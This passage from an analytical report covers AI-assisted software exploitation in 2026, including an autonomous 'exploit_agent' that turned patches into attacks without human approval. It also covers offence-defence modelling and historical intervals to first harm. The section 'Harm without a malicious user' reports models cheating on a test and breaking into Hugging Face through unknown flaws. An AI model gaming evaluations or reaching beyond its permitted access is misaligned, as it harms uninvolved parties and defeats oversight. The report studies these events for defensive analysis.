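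These clues are good evidence that AI wrote the script. They are weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google bases its case for AI discovery on the type of flaw. A programmer had written an exception into the login procedure that contradicted the procedure's purpose. A fuzzer would not detect this, since nothing crashes, but a language model can compare what the code does with what the programmer seems to have intended. A careful human reader could make the same comparison, so it remains uncertain whether AI found the flaw.

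It is also doubtful that the exploit hurt anyone, and the evidence so far shows at most an attempted attack. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

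Google's report describes other hackers who were still preparing. A North Korean group had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Some hackers were experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which they could give to a model as examples.

### From patch to attack, August to November 2026

By the autumn, attackers had probably used AI-written exploits against real organisations. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days in late August, and nobody has said whether AI helped to find them. Within a day of public disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign began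 that hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, believes the attackers had used language models to build their exploits. In one case, the attackers took control of a whole network within minutes.

Google reported a more automated operation on 16 November. Its analysts had found a server that its owner had left open to the internet. The server ran a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced a patch, the system compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, without needing human approval for any step. In September, Google had said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

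Comments in the settings were in Russian, and one described the system as a "pilot". Another was an instruction for whoever set it up to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like advice from a chatbot. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

David Brumley and his colleagues had demonstrated the same basic idea, generating exploits from patches, in 2008, about 18 years before the first known criminal use of an automatic system. Their method handled only patches that added simple checks, while language models can read almost any change to a program.

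Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the server also held data stolen from victims, which makes it nearly certain that someone was harmed. Some of that harm probably came from exploit_agent's own exploits. However, the server also held programs for guessing passwords and for removing hidden access points that rival hackers had left on websites, so the thefts may instead have involved stolen passwords or an older break-in.

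Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop, though it may have happened before. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven incidents in which attackers used AI agents, including a campaign in Taiwan that stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. But the attackers usually got in through a weak or badly configured login, which requires no skill at finding flaws in code.

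Some of the agents in these attacks came from legitimate security work. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, a free tool called ARTEX, since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Like Metasploit, ARTEX is useful to both penetration testers and criminals. Such tools are still relatively easy to detect.

The first harm is easy to misdate because early reports may be partly withdrawn. In October the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers had used two new flaws, together called PHP2Shell, to enter a European government agency, and that the commands they ran afterwards looked like an AI agent's. The company later withdrew its claim about how the attackers got in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said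 the company could not confirm that they had used those flaws.

### Harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face while cheating on a test. It was the most sophisticated known break-in of the year, and no criminal was behind it. According to Epoch AI, the models used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases that year in which models under test had entered outside systems.

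These cases do not count as first harm if the term requires a person who means to injure, destroy or steal. OpenAI's staff wanted to measure the model and had no grievance against Hugging Face. The closest precedent among earlier hacking tools is the Morris worm. Its author also said he intended no damage, but unlike OpenAI's staff, he released his program on the internet on purpose.

"Accident" is not quite the right word for the incident either. When Orville Wright's aeroplane crashed and killed Thomas Selfridge, the machine had failed, but in July the models successfully did what an attacker would have wanted. Epoch AI notes that it would have been a serious crime if a human had done it. Unlike Selfridge, who had agreed to fly, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and in that respect it was more like the ranch families near the Trinity site.

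For dating purposes, it is best to record the July incident separately from malicious attacks. The time until a malicious attack depends on who has the model and what they want, while the time until an accident like this depends mainly on how well companies isolate their tests, so a figure that combined them would measure neither. It could be argued that the harm was deliberate because the models were pursuing a goal, but that depends on whether a language model can intend something in the relevant sense, and philosophers disagree about this. The incident can be recorded separately without settling that question.

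The incident should still be recorded, because keeping a model away from criminals gives no protection against this kind of accident. It was also a milestone because it settled much of what Heelan had left open in January. An AI system had found unknown flaws and used them in a real company's live systems, where a wrong move could have ended the attempt. Epoch AI argues that this ability should have surprised nobody, since tests on simulated networks had already pointed to it, but a simulation is weaker evidence than an actual break-in.

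### The interval under different definitions

The criminals' zero-day, the Hugging Face incident and exploit_agent have no exact dates, so the table uses the day each was publicly announced, and the true intervals are somewhat shorter. A minus sign means the harm came before the milestone.

| Harm | Date | Since Big Sleep (October 2024) | Since Heelan's exploits (January 2026) | Since Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) |
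|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with an AI agent | Mid-September 2025 | 11 months | −4 months | −7 months |
| Criminals' zero-day, possibly never used | 11 May 2026 | 19 months | 4 months | 34 days |
| Hugging Face, with no malicious user | 21 July 2026 | 21 months | 6 months | 3½ months |
| PaperCut campaign, probably with AI-written exploits | About the start of September 2026 | 23 months | 7 months | 5 months |
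| exploit_agent, with no human in the loop | 16 November 2026 | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |

Counting from Otto's experiment, the first good evidence that a beginner can find flaws with free models, would make every interval negative because the attacks came before it. Counting from DARPA's final in August 2025 would make the interval to the espionage campaign about one month.

The negative figures mean that attackers did not need the later milestone. The spies of 2025 managed with a model much weaker than Mythos Preview because they used it mainly for speed and labour. The short intervals after April 2026 can also mislead. Google did not identify the model behind the criminals' script, but they more likely used an older one, because 34 days is very little time for a gang to get hold of a restricted model, find a flaw with it and plan a large attack.

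The best estimate of the time from a public demonstration to deliberate harm through AI-written exploits is probably 23 months, from Big Sleep to the PaperCut campaign. This interval starts with a real find and ends with an attack that had real victims. Its main weakness is that GreyNoise believes AI wrote the exploits but has not confirmed it. For AI-assisted hacking of any kind, 11 months is the more relevant figure.

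A stricter definition would require AI to find a flaw that nobody else knew about, and a malicious person to use it successfully against a victim. There seems to be no confirmed case as of early December 2026, 26 months after Big Sleep. The criminals' exploit from May comes close, but it may never have worked on a real target, and a human may have found the flaw. The Hugging Face break-in involved unknown flaws and a victim, but no malicious user. PaperCut and exploit_agent involved flaws that were already public.

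One reason may be that n-days are an easier option for attackers. Google's analysts think pointing AI at them may be more efficient than searching for zero-days, because a patch narrows down where to look. As long as many organisations are slow to install patches, attackers gain little from looking for new flaws.

The strict first harm may also have happened already without anyone noticing. Google recognised the script in May largely by its tutorial-style comments and invented score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

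## Whether attackers or defenders gain when flaws become cheap to find

Attackers and defenders both now use AI to find flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that attackers can never use those flaws again. Another AI agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups followed within the week. Defenders found the flaws first in both cases, so finding a flaw first does not determine who benefits.

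### What the balance measures

The *offence-defence balance* is the degree to which a change in technology favours attackers or defenders. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, proposed the idea in 1978 to help explain when states are likely to fight, since a state has less reason to attack if defending is easier. On land, defenders have usually had the advantage, and a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender.

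Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found no consensus after decades of debate on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computing, though many people believe attackers do. This is partly because people measure different things, such as how often attacks happen, how much damage they do, or how much each side spends. Cost is especially hard to estimate, and published figures for a hacking operation differ by a factor of a million. The measures can also move in opposite directions. If attacks became cheaper while victims got better at recovering, there could be more attacks and less damage.

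Lohn collected nine standard arguments for each side. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and doubts that a single verdict is possible.

For software flaws, a narrower measure that is easier to define is how long attackers can use a flaw before defenders close it. It leaves out how much damage the attackers do in that time.

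### A model of two searchers

The flaw in Ferry went unnoticed for years. Suppose that during that time attackers and defenders were both searching the program, and neither knew what the other had found. Attackers find the flaw at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year. The model and its numbers are only an illustration, but they separate some effects that are easy to confuse.

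Let *a* be 0.1 and *d* be 0.3. Working alone, attackers would need ten years on average to find the flaw, and defenders three years and four months. Each side's chance of making the first discovery is in proportion to its rate, so attackers come first with probability

*a*/(*a* + *d*) = 0.1/0.4 = 25 per cent.

If they do, they have the flaw to themselves until defenders find it too, which takes another 1/*d* on average, or 40 months. (The defenders' earlier searching does not shorten the wait, because the model gives them the same chance every month.) In the other 75 per cent of cases, attackers never have the flaw to themselves. The average over all cases is therefore

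*a*/(*a* + *d*) × 1/*d* = *a*/(*d*(*a* + *d*)) = 10 months.

The table shows what happens if AI makes one side or both ten times faster.

| Case | *a* | *d* | Attackers come first | Average time they hold the flaw alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 10 months |
| Both sides ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 25% | 1 month |
| Only defenders faster | 0.1 | 3 | 3% | 4 days |
| Only attackers faster | 1 | 0.3 | 77% | 31 months |

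If both sides become ten times faster, attackers find the flaw first as often as before, but they hold it alone for a tenth as long. Faster defenders can reduce the average time attackers hold the flaw alone almost to zero, while faster attackers cannot raise it above 1/*d*, the average time defenders take to find the flaw. This is a reason for some optimism if everyone has the same tools.

The drawback of the speed-up appears only when there are many flaws. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws like Ferry's, none of them found yet, and users take two months to install each patch. After two months, about 50 flaws are public but still unpatched on some machines at the old rates, compared with nearly 400 at the new rates. Attackers' secret collection also peaks sooner. It reaches about 105 flaws in either case, but takes three and a half months at the new rates instead of almost three years.

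The time the average flaw is open to attack falls from 12 months to three. The secret period shrinks from ten months to one, but users still take two months to patch, so slow patching's share of the exposure rises from a sixth to two-thirds. Attackers lose overall, but much of their remaining opportunity comes in the first few months. Schneier expects roughly this sequence, with more danger in the short term and an advantage for defenders later.

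### How often two people find the same flaw

The model assumes that attackers and defenders search independently and that every flaw is equally hard to find. Two studies from 2017 give some idea of how unrealistic these assumptions are.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare access to the records of a group of exploit developers, given the pseudonym BUSBY. The records cover more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the flaws in the group's stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76 per cent in a typical year, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

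The exploits in the collection stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If outsiders had found flaws at a constant rate, as in the model, a quarter of the exploits would have stayed secret for less than two years and a quarter for more than 9.6. The actual figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years, so a constant rate is a fair approximation, except that outsiders found some flaws earlier than this rate predicts, presumably because they were easier to find.

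*Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), found more overlap. (This is the same Schneier.) At least two parties had independently reported 12.7 per cent of the 2,679 flaws it examined in four widely used products. The share was 21.9 per cent for Google's Android phone software, 14 per cent for Firefox, 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser and 3.5 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure represents only two flaws out of 57, and it leaves out at least one famous case. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credited only one of them.

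An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Herr and his colleagues then found that many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automatic fuzzer or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After they checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

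More than 60 per cent of the repeat finds in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first find. Researchers may tend to look in the same places at the same time. Quick fixes by the makers would also produce this pattern, since nobody reports a flaw that is no longer there. For the same reason, the 12.7 per cent figure probably understates how many of the flaws somebody else would eventually have found.

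Neither study measured how often attackers find what defenders have found. Herr and colleagues counted people who report flaws to the maker, while Ablon and Bogart compared a private stockpile with public knowledge. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of stockpiling worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw in secret. It also notes that the stockpile came from one group, is small and may be unusual.

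Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap may be low because flaws are very hard to find, because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one, or both. If flaws are scarce, each repair takes something valuable from attackers. But if they are plentiful, an attacker who loses one can switch to another, so repairs make little difference until defenders have fixed most of them.

Overlap was also low because exploit developers and public researchers used different methods, and fuzzing tends to find different flaws than a person reading code does. Their methods would differ less if both sides asked similar AI models to read the same files. More overlap would help defenders, because their repairs would more often remove flaws that attackers also had. But it would make it riskier to keep a reported flaw quiet for 90 days while the maker writes a patch. In the model, the chance that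 attackers find such a flaw during the wait rises from about 2 per cent to 22 per cent when they become ten times faster.

### Published and exploited flaws in 2026

The best early figures on AI-found flaws come from VulnCheck, a company that keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 1,061 catalogued flaws found with the help of AI, and evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for flaws in general. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others.

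The two percentages are not really comparable, however. VulnCheck calculated the general one by dividing the 495 flaws it added to its list between January and June by the number of flaws published in those months, which must have been about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without them, the rate for new flaws was at most about 1 per cent. AI-found flaws may therefore have attracted attackers somewhat more often than others, though 14 cases are too few to be sure.

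According to Markovic, Google's analysts found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. The analysts think this is largely because people often point their AI agents at the most sensitive parts of a system.

A more basic limitation is that VulnCheck's count of 1,061 includes only flaws that somebody reported. Criminals who find flaws with AI don't report them. The count can therefore show whether attackers exploit the flaws AI finds for defenders, but it provides very little evidence about the flaws AI finds for attackers.

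VulnCheck reports that Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings under Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview to repair important software. VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had used one of those. The rate of attack is better measured against the 126, because attackers could not read about the nearly 22,900 findings that had no CVE. That rate is 0.8 per cent, but a sample of 126 is too small to distinguish it from the general rate.

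The half-year also ended too soon to show the full effect of AI flaw-finding tools. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing started only in April and Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own flaw-finding systems in May. Microsoft's monthly update for July fixed a record 622 flaws, up from the previous record of 206 in June.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Even so, attackers had used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

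AI probably does not account for all of the new disclosures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, writes that many came from a handful of companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink. He also cites American government figures that show submissions to the national flaw database had already risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025.

Most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public. New zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If Google's totals include zero-days, attacks on already public flaws rose from two or three a month to six or seven. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months. Google attributes this to attackers quickly turning selected, dangerous flaws into weapons, possibly with the help of AI.

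In the model, zero-day attacks should increase at the same rate as disclosures if both sides speed up equally. They increased by much less, which might mean that defenders have so far gained more from AI than attackers have. But a gang or a spy agency does not use every flaw it has. If it needs only a few for the operations it can manage, it could find ten times as many without carrying out many more zero-day attacks. The evidence is encouraging for defenders, but not very strong.

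### Eighty days and minus seven days

Two widely quoted figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. VulnCheck reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant, Google's unit for investigating break-ins, puts the mean time-to-exploit for 2025 at minus seven days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes this to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists.

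A median and a mean can differ this much even for a single set of flaws. Suppose attackers first used five flaws 400 days before the patch, 5 days before it, and 80, 90 and 200 days after it. The median, or middle value, is 80 days after the patch, but the mean is 7 days before it because one very early attack outweighs the others.

The real figures also describe different flaws and use different dates:

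| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch | First exploitation | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracked for 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws of any age, added in January–June 2026 | Median of 80 days |

VulnCheck's list has a long median delay mainly because it includes many old flaws. Attackers had used 23 per cent of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, and another 15 per cent within a month. But for 30 per cent, the first evidence of attacks came more than a year after publication, and for 55 flaws, more than four years after. A flaw published in 2021 and first attacked in 2026 enters the list with a delay of about five years, however quickly attackers used flaws published in 2026.

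Another company's figures show how much the results depend on which list of flaws is used. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long flaws take to reach the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median time fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. VulnCheck put real, vulnerable machines on the internet as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

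The mean in Mandiant's series fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Nearly all of that drop came before AI agents could write many exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause. Kutscher says that most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

Patching is still worthwhile even when the average is negative. For 61 per cent of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, the first known attack came more than a month after publication. If a patch was available by then, as it usually is, an organisation that installed it within the month would have been safe from those attacks.

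### What the counts leave out

Counts of exploited flaws include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Kutscher describes spies who put hidden programs on routers and similar equipment, where ordinary security software cannot run, and in some cases remained there for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, they can no longer tell how the spies got in. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day figures may be incomplete and will change as people uncover past incidents.

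This affects recent months most. A flaw that attackers started using quietly in August 2026 may not appear in the figures until 2027. The apparent gap between disclosures and attacks could therefore shrink as earlier attacks are added to the figures, even if no new ones occur.

Counts also give every flaw the same weight. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. Attacks using EternalBlue cost billions of dollars, but it would count as one flaw on such a list, the same as a flaw in an add-on that a few hundred sites use. If AI let attackers find one more flaw like EternalBlue every year, the total would hardly change.

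Some omissions hide the benefits of AI instead. CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Companies that run software on their own servers often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE, and their customers never hear about it. No list records the attacks that were prevented because somebody fixed the flaw first, even though preventing attacks is the main thing defenders hope to gain.

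### Patching, and machines nobody can patch

For defenders, then, much depends on what happens after a flaw is found. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compiles reports by the security company Edgescan, which found that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws. That has hardly changed since 2019. The two months in the model are about the middle of this range.

Writing an exploit for a known flaw now takes much less time. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's collection took a median of 22 days to develop, and one in ten took more than 90. *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. These exploits only help someone who already has limited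 access to a machine and wants full control of it. Still, a defender who waits two months to patch can no longer assume that an attacker will need most of that time to write the exploit.

Software makers are struggling as well. Anthropic published a ledger of 1,611 findings with a 90-day disclosure deadline. By 21 July it showed only 27 patches, according to Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck. The ledger probably misses some patches, since Anthropic had counted 75 by May, but both numbers are small. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) warns that AI can produce reports much faster than engineers can check them, and advises companies to use it only on their most important code.

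CISA now tells American government agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. Most organisations take far longer, and hurried patches can break things. But the short deadline makes sense under the model, because once discovery is fast, cutting the patching time from two months to one helps as much as eliminating the secret period altogether.

In the long run, defenders' prospects depend on whether flaws become scarce. Once defenders have fixed the old flaws, monthly disclosures should fall back to the number of new ones that programmers introduce. Schneier expects AI to write safer software and check it before release, so that few new flaws reach users. This is plausible for a browser, whose maker can test every version and send updates automatically, but less certain for companies that use AI to produce much more code without checking it properly.

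The optimistic argument does not apply to machines that nobody can update. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product whose maker no longer issues fixes. In the model, a flaw that a defender finds eventually gets fixed, but a flaw in an abandoned router never does. Publishing the flaw may persuade some owners to replace the router, but for those who keep it, publication mainly helps attackers find the flaw.

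## The argument from historical precedent, premise by premise

People who reason from history about AI and software flaws tend to expect either serious harm soon or more of what computer security has already faced. Few of them write out every step of their argument, so the two arguments below are reconstructions, and the people named with them would probably each dispute a step or two.

The argument for alarm goes like this:

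1. People have turned powerful technologies to harm within years of getting them to work.
2. When it took longer, the cause was a shortage of materials, skill or organisation.
3. Finding software flaws with AI requires little of any of these.
4. Many people are already willing to attack computers.
5. Therefore, serious harm should come soon.

Krishnan, who compared Mythos Preview to the atomic bomb in *War on the Rocks*, comes closest to accepting the whole argument. He thinks such models will give nearly anyone coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have, and in April 2026 he estimated that the United States had about 18 months to prepare. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, adds that much of the world's critical infrastructure runs on outdated software and that attempts to contain the technology will probably fail.

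The argument for calm goes like this:

1. Earlier hacking tools raised similar fears, most of which did not come true.
2. Capable states and criminals could already break into the targets they wanted.
3. Finding flaws is seldom what limits attackers.
4. Defenders get the same tools.
5. Therefore, change should be gradual.

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the flyingpenguin blog, relies mainly on the earlier scares. James Lewis, in an article for the think tank CEPA on the myths of Mythos, relies on what states and criminals could already do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for defence and for gradual change in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before Mythos Preview existed. They regard AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet.

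Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, fits neither group. On ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, he and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, agreed that the model was a very large advance but that cyber operations were "still the same game".

### The cases side by side

The alarm argument begins with a claim about intervals, and the cases in this history can test it. The first interval in the table starts with a demonstration, and the second starts with a version that worked well enough to use or that people other than its makers could get.

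| Technology | From demonstration to first harm | From working version to first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 141 years (1774–1915) | 27 years (liquid in cylinders, 1888) |
| Dynamite | 3 years (1867–1870) | 3 years (usable from the start) |
| Aircraft | 7.9 years (1903–1911) | 6.1 years (1905) |
| Liquid-fuelled rocket | 18.5 years (1926–1944) | 1.9 years (1942) |
| Nerve agents | 47 years (1936–1984) | About 41 years (bulk production, about 1943) |
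| Nuclear fission | 6.6 years (1938–1945) | 21 days (Trinity test) |
| Consumer drones | 6 years (2010–2016) | 3.8 years (2013) |
| EternalBlue, not counting espionage | More than 5 years (to 2017) | At most 18 days (leak) |
| Mousepox experiment | Almost 26 years, no known harm | Not started |
| Synthetic poliovirus | 24 years, no known harm | Not started |
| Reconstructed 1918 flu | 21 years, no known harm | Not started |
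| H5N1 flu in ferrets | 14 years, no known harm | Not started |
| Cyber Grand Challenge systems | 10 years, no known harm | Not started |
| Synthetic horsepox | Almost 9 years, no known harm | Not started |
| Fuzzing, SATAN, Metasploit | No dated first harm | No dated first harm |
| AI-written exploits | 1.9 years (October 2024–September 2026) | 7 months (January 2026) |

"Not started" means nobody is known to have turned the result into something an attacker could use. The table omits the Gatling gun because it was a weapon from the beginning. It also omits the Morris worm and the break-in at Hugging Face because nobody seems to have intended the damage.

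For the eight technologies with a dated first harm, the median interval is about seven years from the demonstration and about three and a half years from the working version. The mean would be misleading because chlorine alone raises it to 29 years in the first column. The medians exclude AI because it is the case the others are supposed to predict. AI's figures also depend unusually heavily on the choice of milestone. Counting from David Brumley's 2008 demonstration of automatic exploits, its interval would be about 18 years.

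So the premise looks right. The trouble is how those eight technologies got into the table.

### Selection bias

The technologies cited as precedents were chosen because they did harm. A historian who sets out to date first harms will look up dynamite and poison gas, not the thousands of inventions that have hurt nobody. The resulting list would show harm following within years even if only one invention in a thousand were ever misused. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises when the way people choose cases depends on the result they are studying.

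The argument for calm has the same problem in reverse. Ottenheimer's examples include the Michelangelo virus of 1992. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, told the press that it would destroy data on millions of computers on 6 March, but almost nothing happened, so people remember it as a scare. A list of scares will always make fear look foolish because it leaves out the fears that came true, such as the physicists' fear of an atomic bomb and the fear of gas shells voiced at The Hague in 1899.

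Even the six technologies without known harm are not a fair sample of harmless ones. The five virus experiments became famous because they frightened governments, which then put controls on some of the work. A better test would start with a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every item under export control in a particular year, and follow each item.

### Harm that may still come

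Leaving out the six quiet technologies creates a second error. Statisticians call a case *censored* if they stopped watching before the event happened. If a patient is still alive when a drug trial ends, for example, the doctors know only that the patient survived at least that long. Likewise, we know only that the interval for synthetic poliovirus is at least 24 years.

The seven-year median excludes these cases, which are among the slowest in the table. Counting each of them as if the harm had occurred today raises the median to about 12 years, which is still too low because the harm has not yet occurred.

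The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. It estimates the share of technologies that have not yet caused harm after a given time. Whenever a technology first causes harm, the method multiplies the share by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number still under observation just before. A censored case counts towards *n* until its observation ends.

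There are 14 technologies at the start. Five did harm within eight years, before any had dropped out, so the share still harmless is 9/14, or 64 per cent. By the time rockets did harm, at 18 and a half years, horsepox, the contest systems and H5N1 had dropped out and six technologies were left. Three more then drop out, leaving only nerve agents and chlorine. After nerve agents did harm, at 47 years, the share is

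9/14 × 5/6 × 1/2 = 27 per cent.

The estimate was still 54 per cent after rockets and first falls below half at 47 years. Including the quiet cases therefore raises the typical interval from seven years to 47.

That figure is too unreliable to plan around because it depends on just two technologies by the end. The method also assumes that the censored cases are otherwise like the rest, but five of the six are viruses, which take laboratory skills that few people have. Without those five, the median drops back to about eight years.

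The first premise is therefore roughly true of technologies that many people can get and use, but there is little evidence for it where the skill is rare. In this respect, AI models that find vulnerabilities are much more like drones than synthetic viruses. Working versions of these models also exist, which is the stage at which the second interval starts. But chlorine and nerve agents went unused for decades after that stage, so a working version does not guarantee early harm either.

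### Materials, skill and motive

The second premise fails as a general account of delay. A shortage of materials, skill or organisation explains much of the delay for rockets and the atomic bomb, but not for chlorine, which factories made by the ton, or nerve agents, which Germany had in bulk but was afraid to use. The aeroplane was delayed first by the lack of a buyer and then by the lack of a war.

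If a lack of motive caused many of the long delays, those delays do less to weaken the alarm argument, because people have had motives for breaking into computers for decades. The argument then depends on the other two premises, that AI makes breaking in easy and that there are attackers ready to use it to do serious damage.

The reporter Otto found a flaw in six hours with free models, which is good evidence that finding one can be easy. But a flaw is only part of an attack. On ChinaTalk, Sulmeyer and Buchanan used a list of five stages from Rob Joyce, who once ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency. The attacker studies the target, gets in, stays in, moves through the network and does something there. Criminals also have to get paid. Krishnan himself describes what the DarkSide gang needed for its 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company: a password from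 a separate data breach, experienced operators and a criminal organisation that could collect the ransom.

The reply is that AI can help with every stage. A speaker on the programme suggested that it might help most with staying inside a network, since an intruder has to blend in with normal activity and adapt as conditions change. Buchanan also described Voidlink, an operation from early 2026 in which one person, or a very small group, had apparently used an AI model to write all the code for a ransomware business. Since then, models have completed whole attacks on simulated networks. Those networks had no human defenders, so the objection still partly holds, though it is weaker than it was in April.

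The premise about willing attackers needs more care, because attackers who are willing to steal may not be willing to destroy. Lewis expects states to keep holding back in peacetime because they don't want to start a larger conflict. Buchanan thinks a government with such a model would use it for spying and keep quiet so that nobody went looking for the flaws. Most criminals want money, and a victim who can't recover has less reason to pay. That leaves terrorists and others who want disruption for its own sake. Buchanan worries about them because American security agencies have given them a lower priority than rival states.

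Attackers can also do far more damage than they intended. Buchanan pointed out that the most destructive past attacks, including NotPetya, spread automatically. But automation does not always help attackers. Russian hackers cut power to part of Ukraine manually in December 2015. When they tried again a year later with an automated program called Crash Override, they made mistakes, and the power was off for only about an hour.

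Krishnan considers the standard objections from cybersecurity scholars. As he summarises them, attackers do well because defenders manage their systems badly, hacking rarely has decisive political effects, and the difficulty of tracing an attack constrains attackers as much as defenders. (Presumably this is because a state cannot coerce anyone who doesn't know where the threat comes from.) He says that all three held before Mythos and no longer do.

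His reasons don't support that. He argues that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must fix them all, and that procurement rules, certification and approvals slow defenders down. But slow approvals are an example of bad management, so he comes closer to restating the first objection than to answering it. He says almost nothing to rebut the other two objections. His case that attacks will become more common is much stronger than his case that they will give small groups the coercive power of a state.

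"Serious harm" also needs a definition. Lewis is calm, but he still expects a surge in cybercrime that will be "damaging and expensive". If a year of constant extortion against hospitals counts as serious, he and Krishnan agree. If the term means many deaths, or damage well beyond NotPetya's $10 billion, no earlier case involving software qualifies, and the intervals in the table don't measure how large the harm was.

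### The nuclear analogy

Krishnan's comparison with the bomb is a common one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years after the discovery of fission. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, international institutions or a country's safety rules for its own industry.

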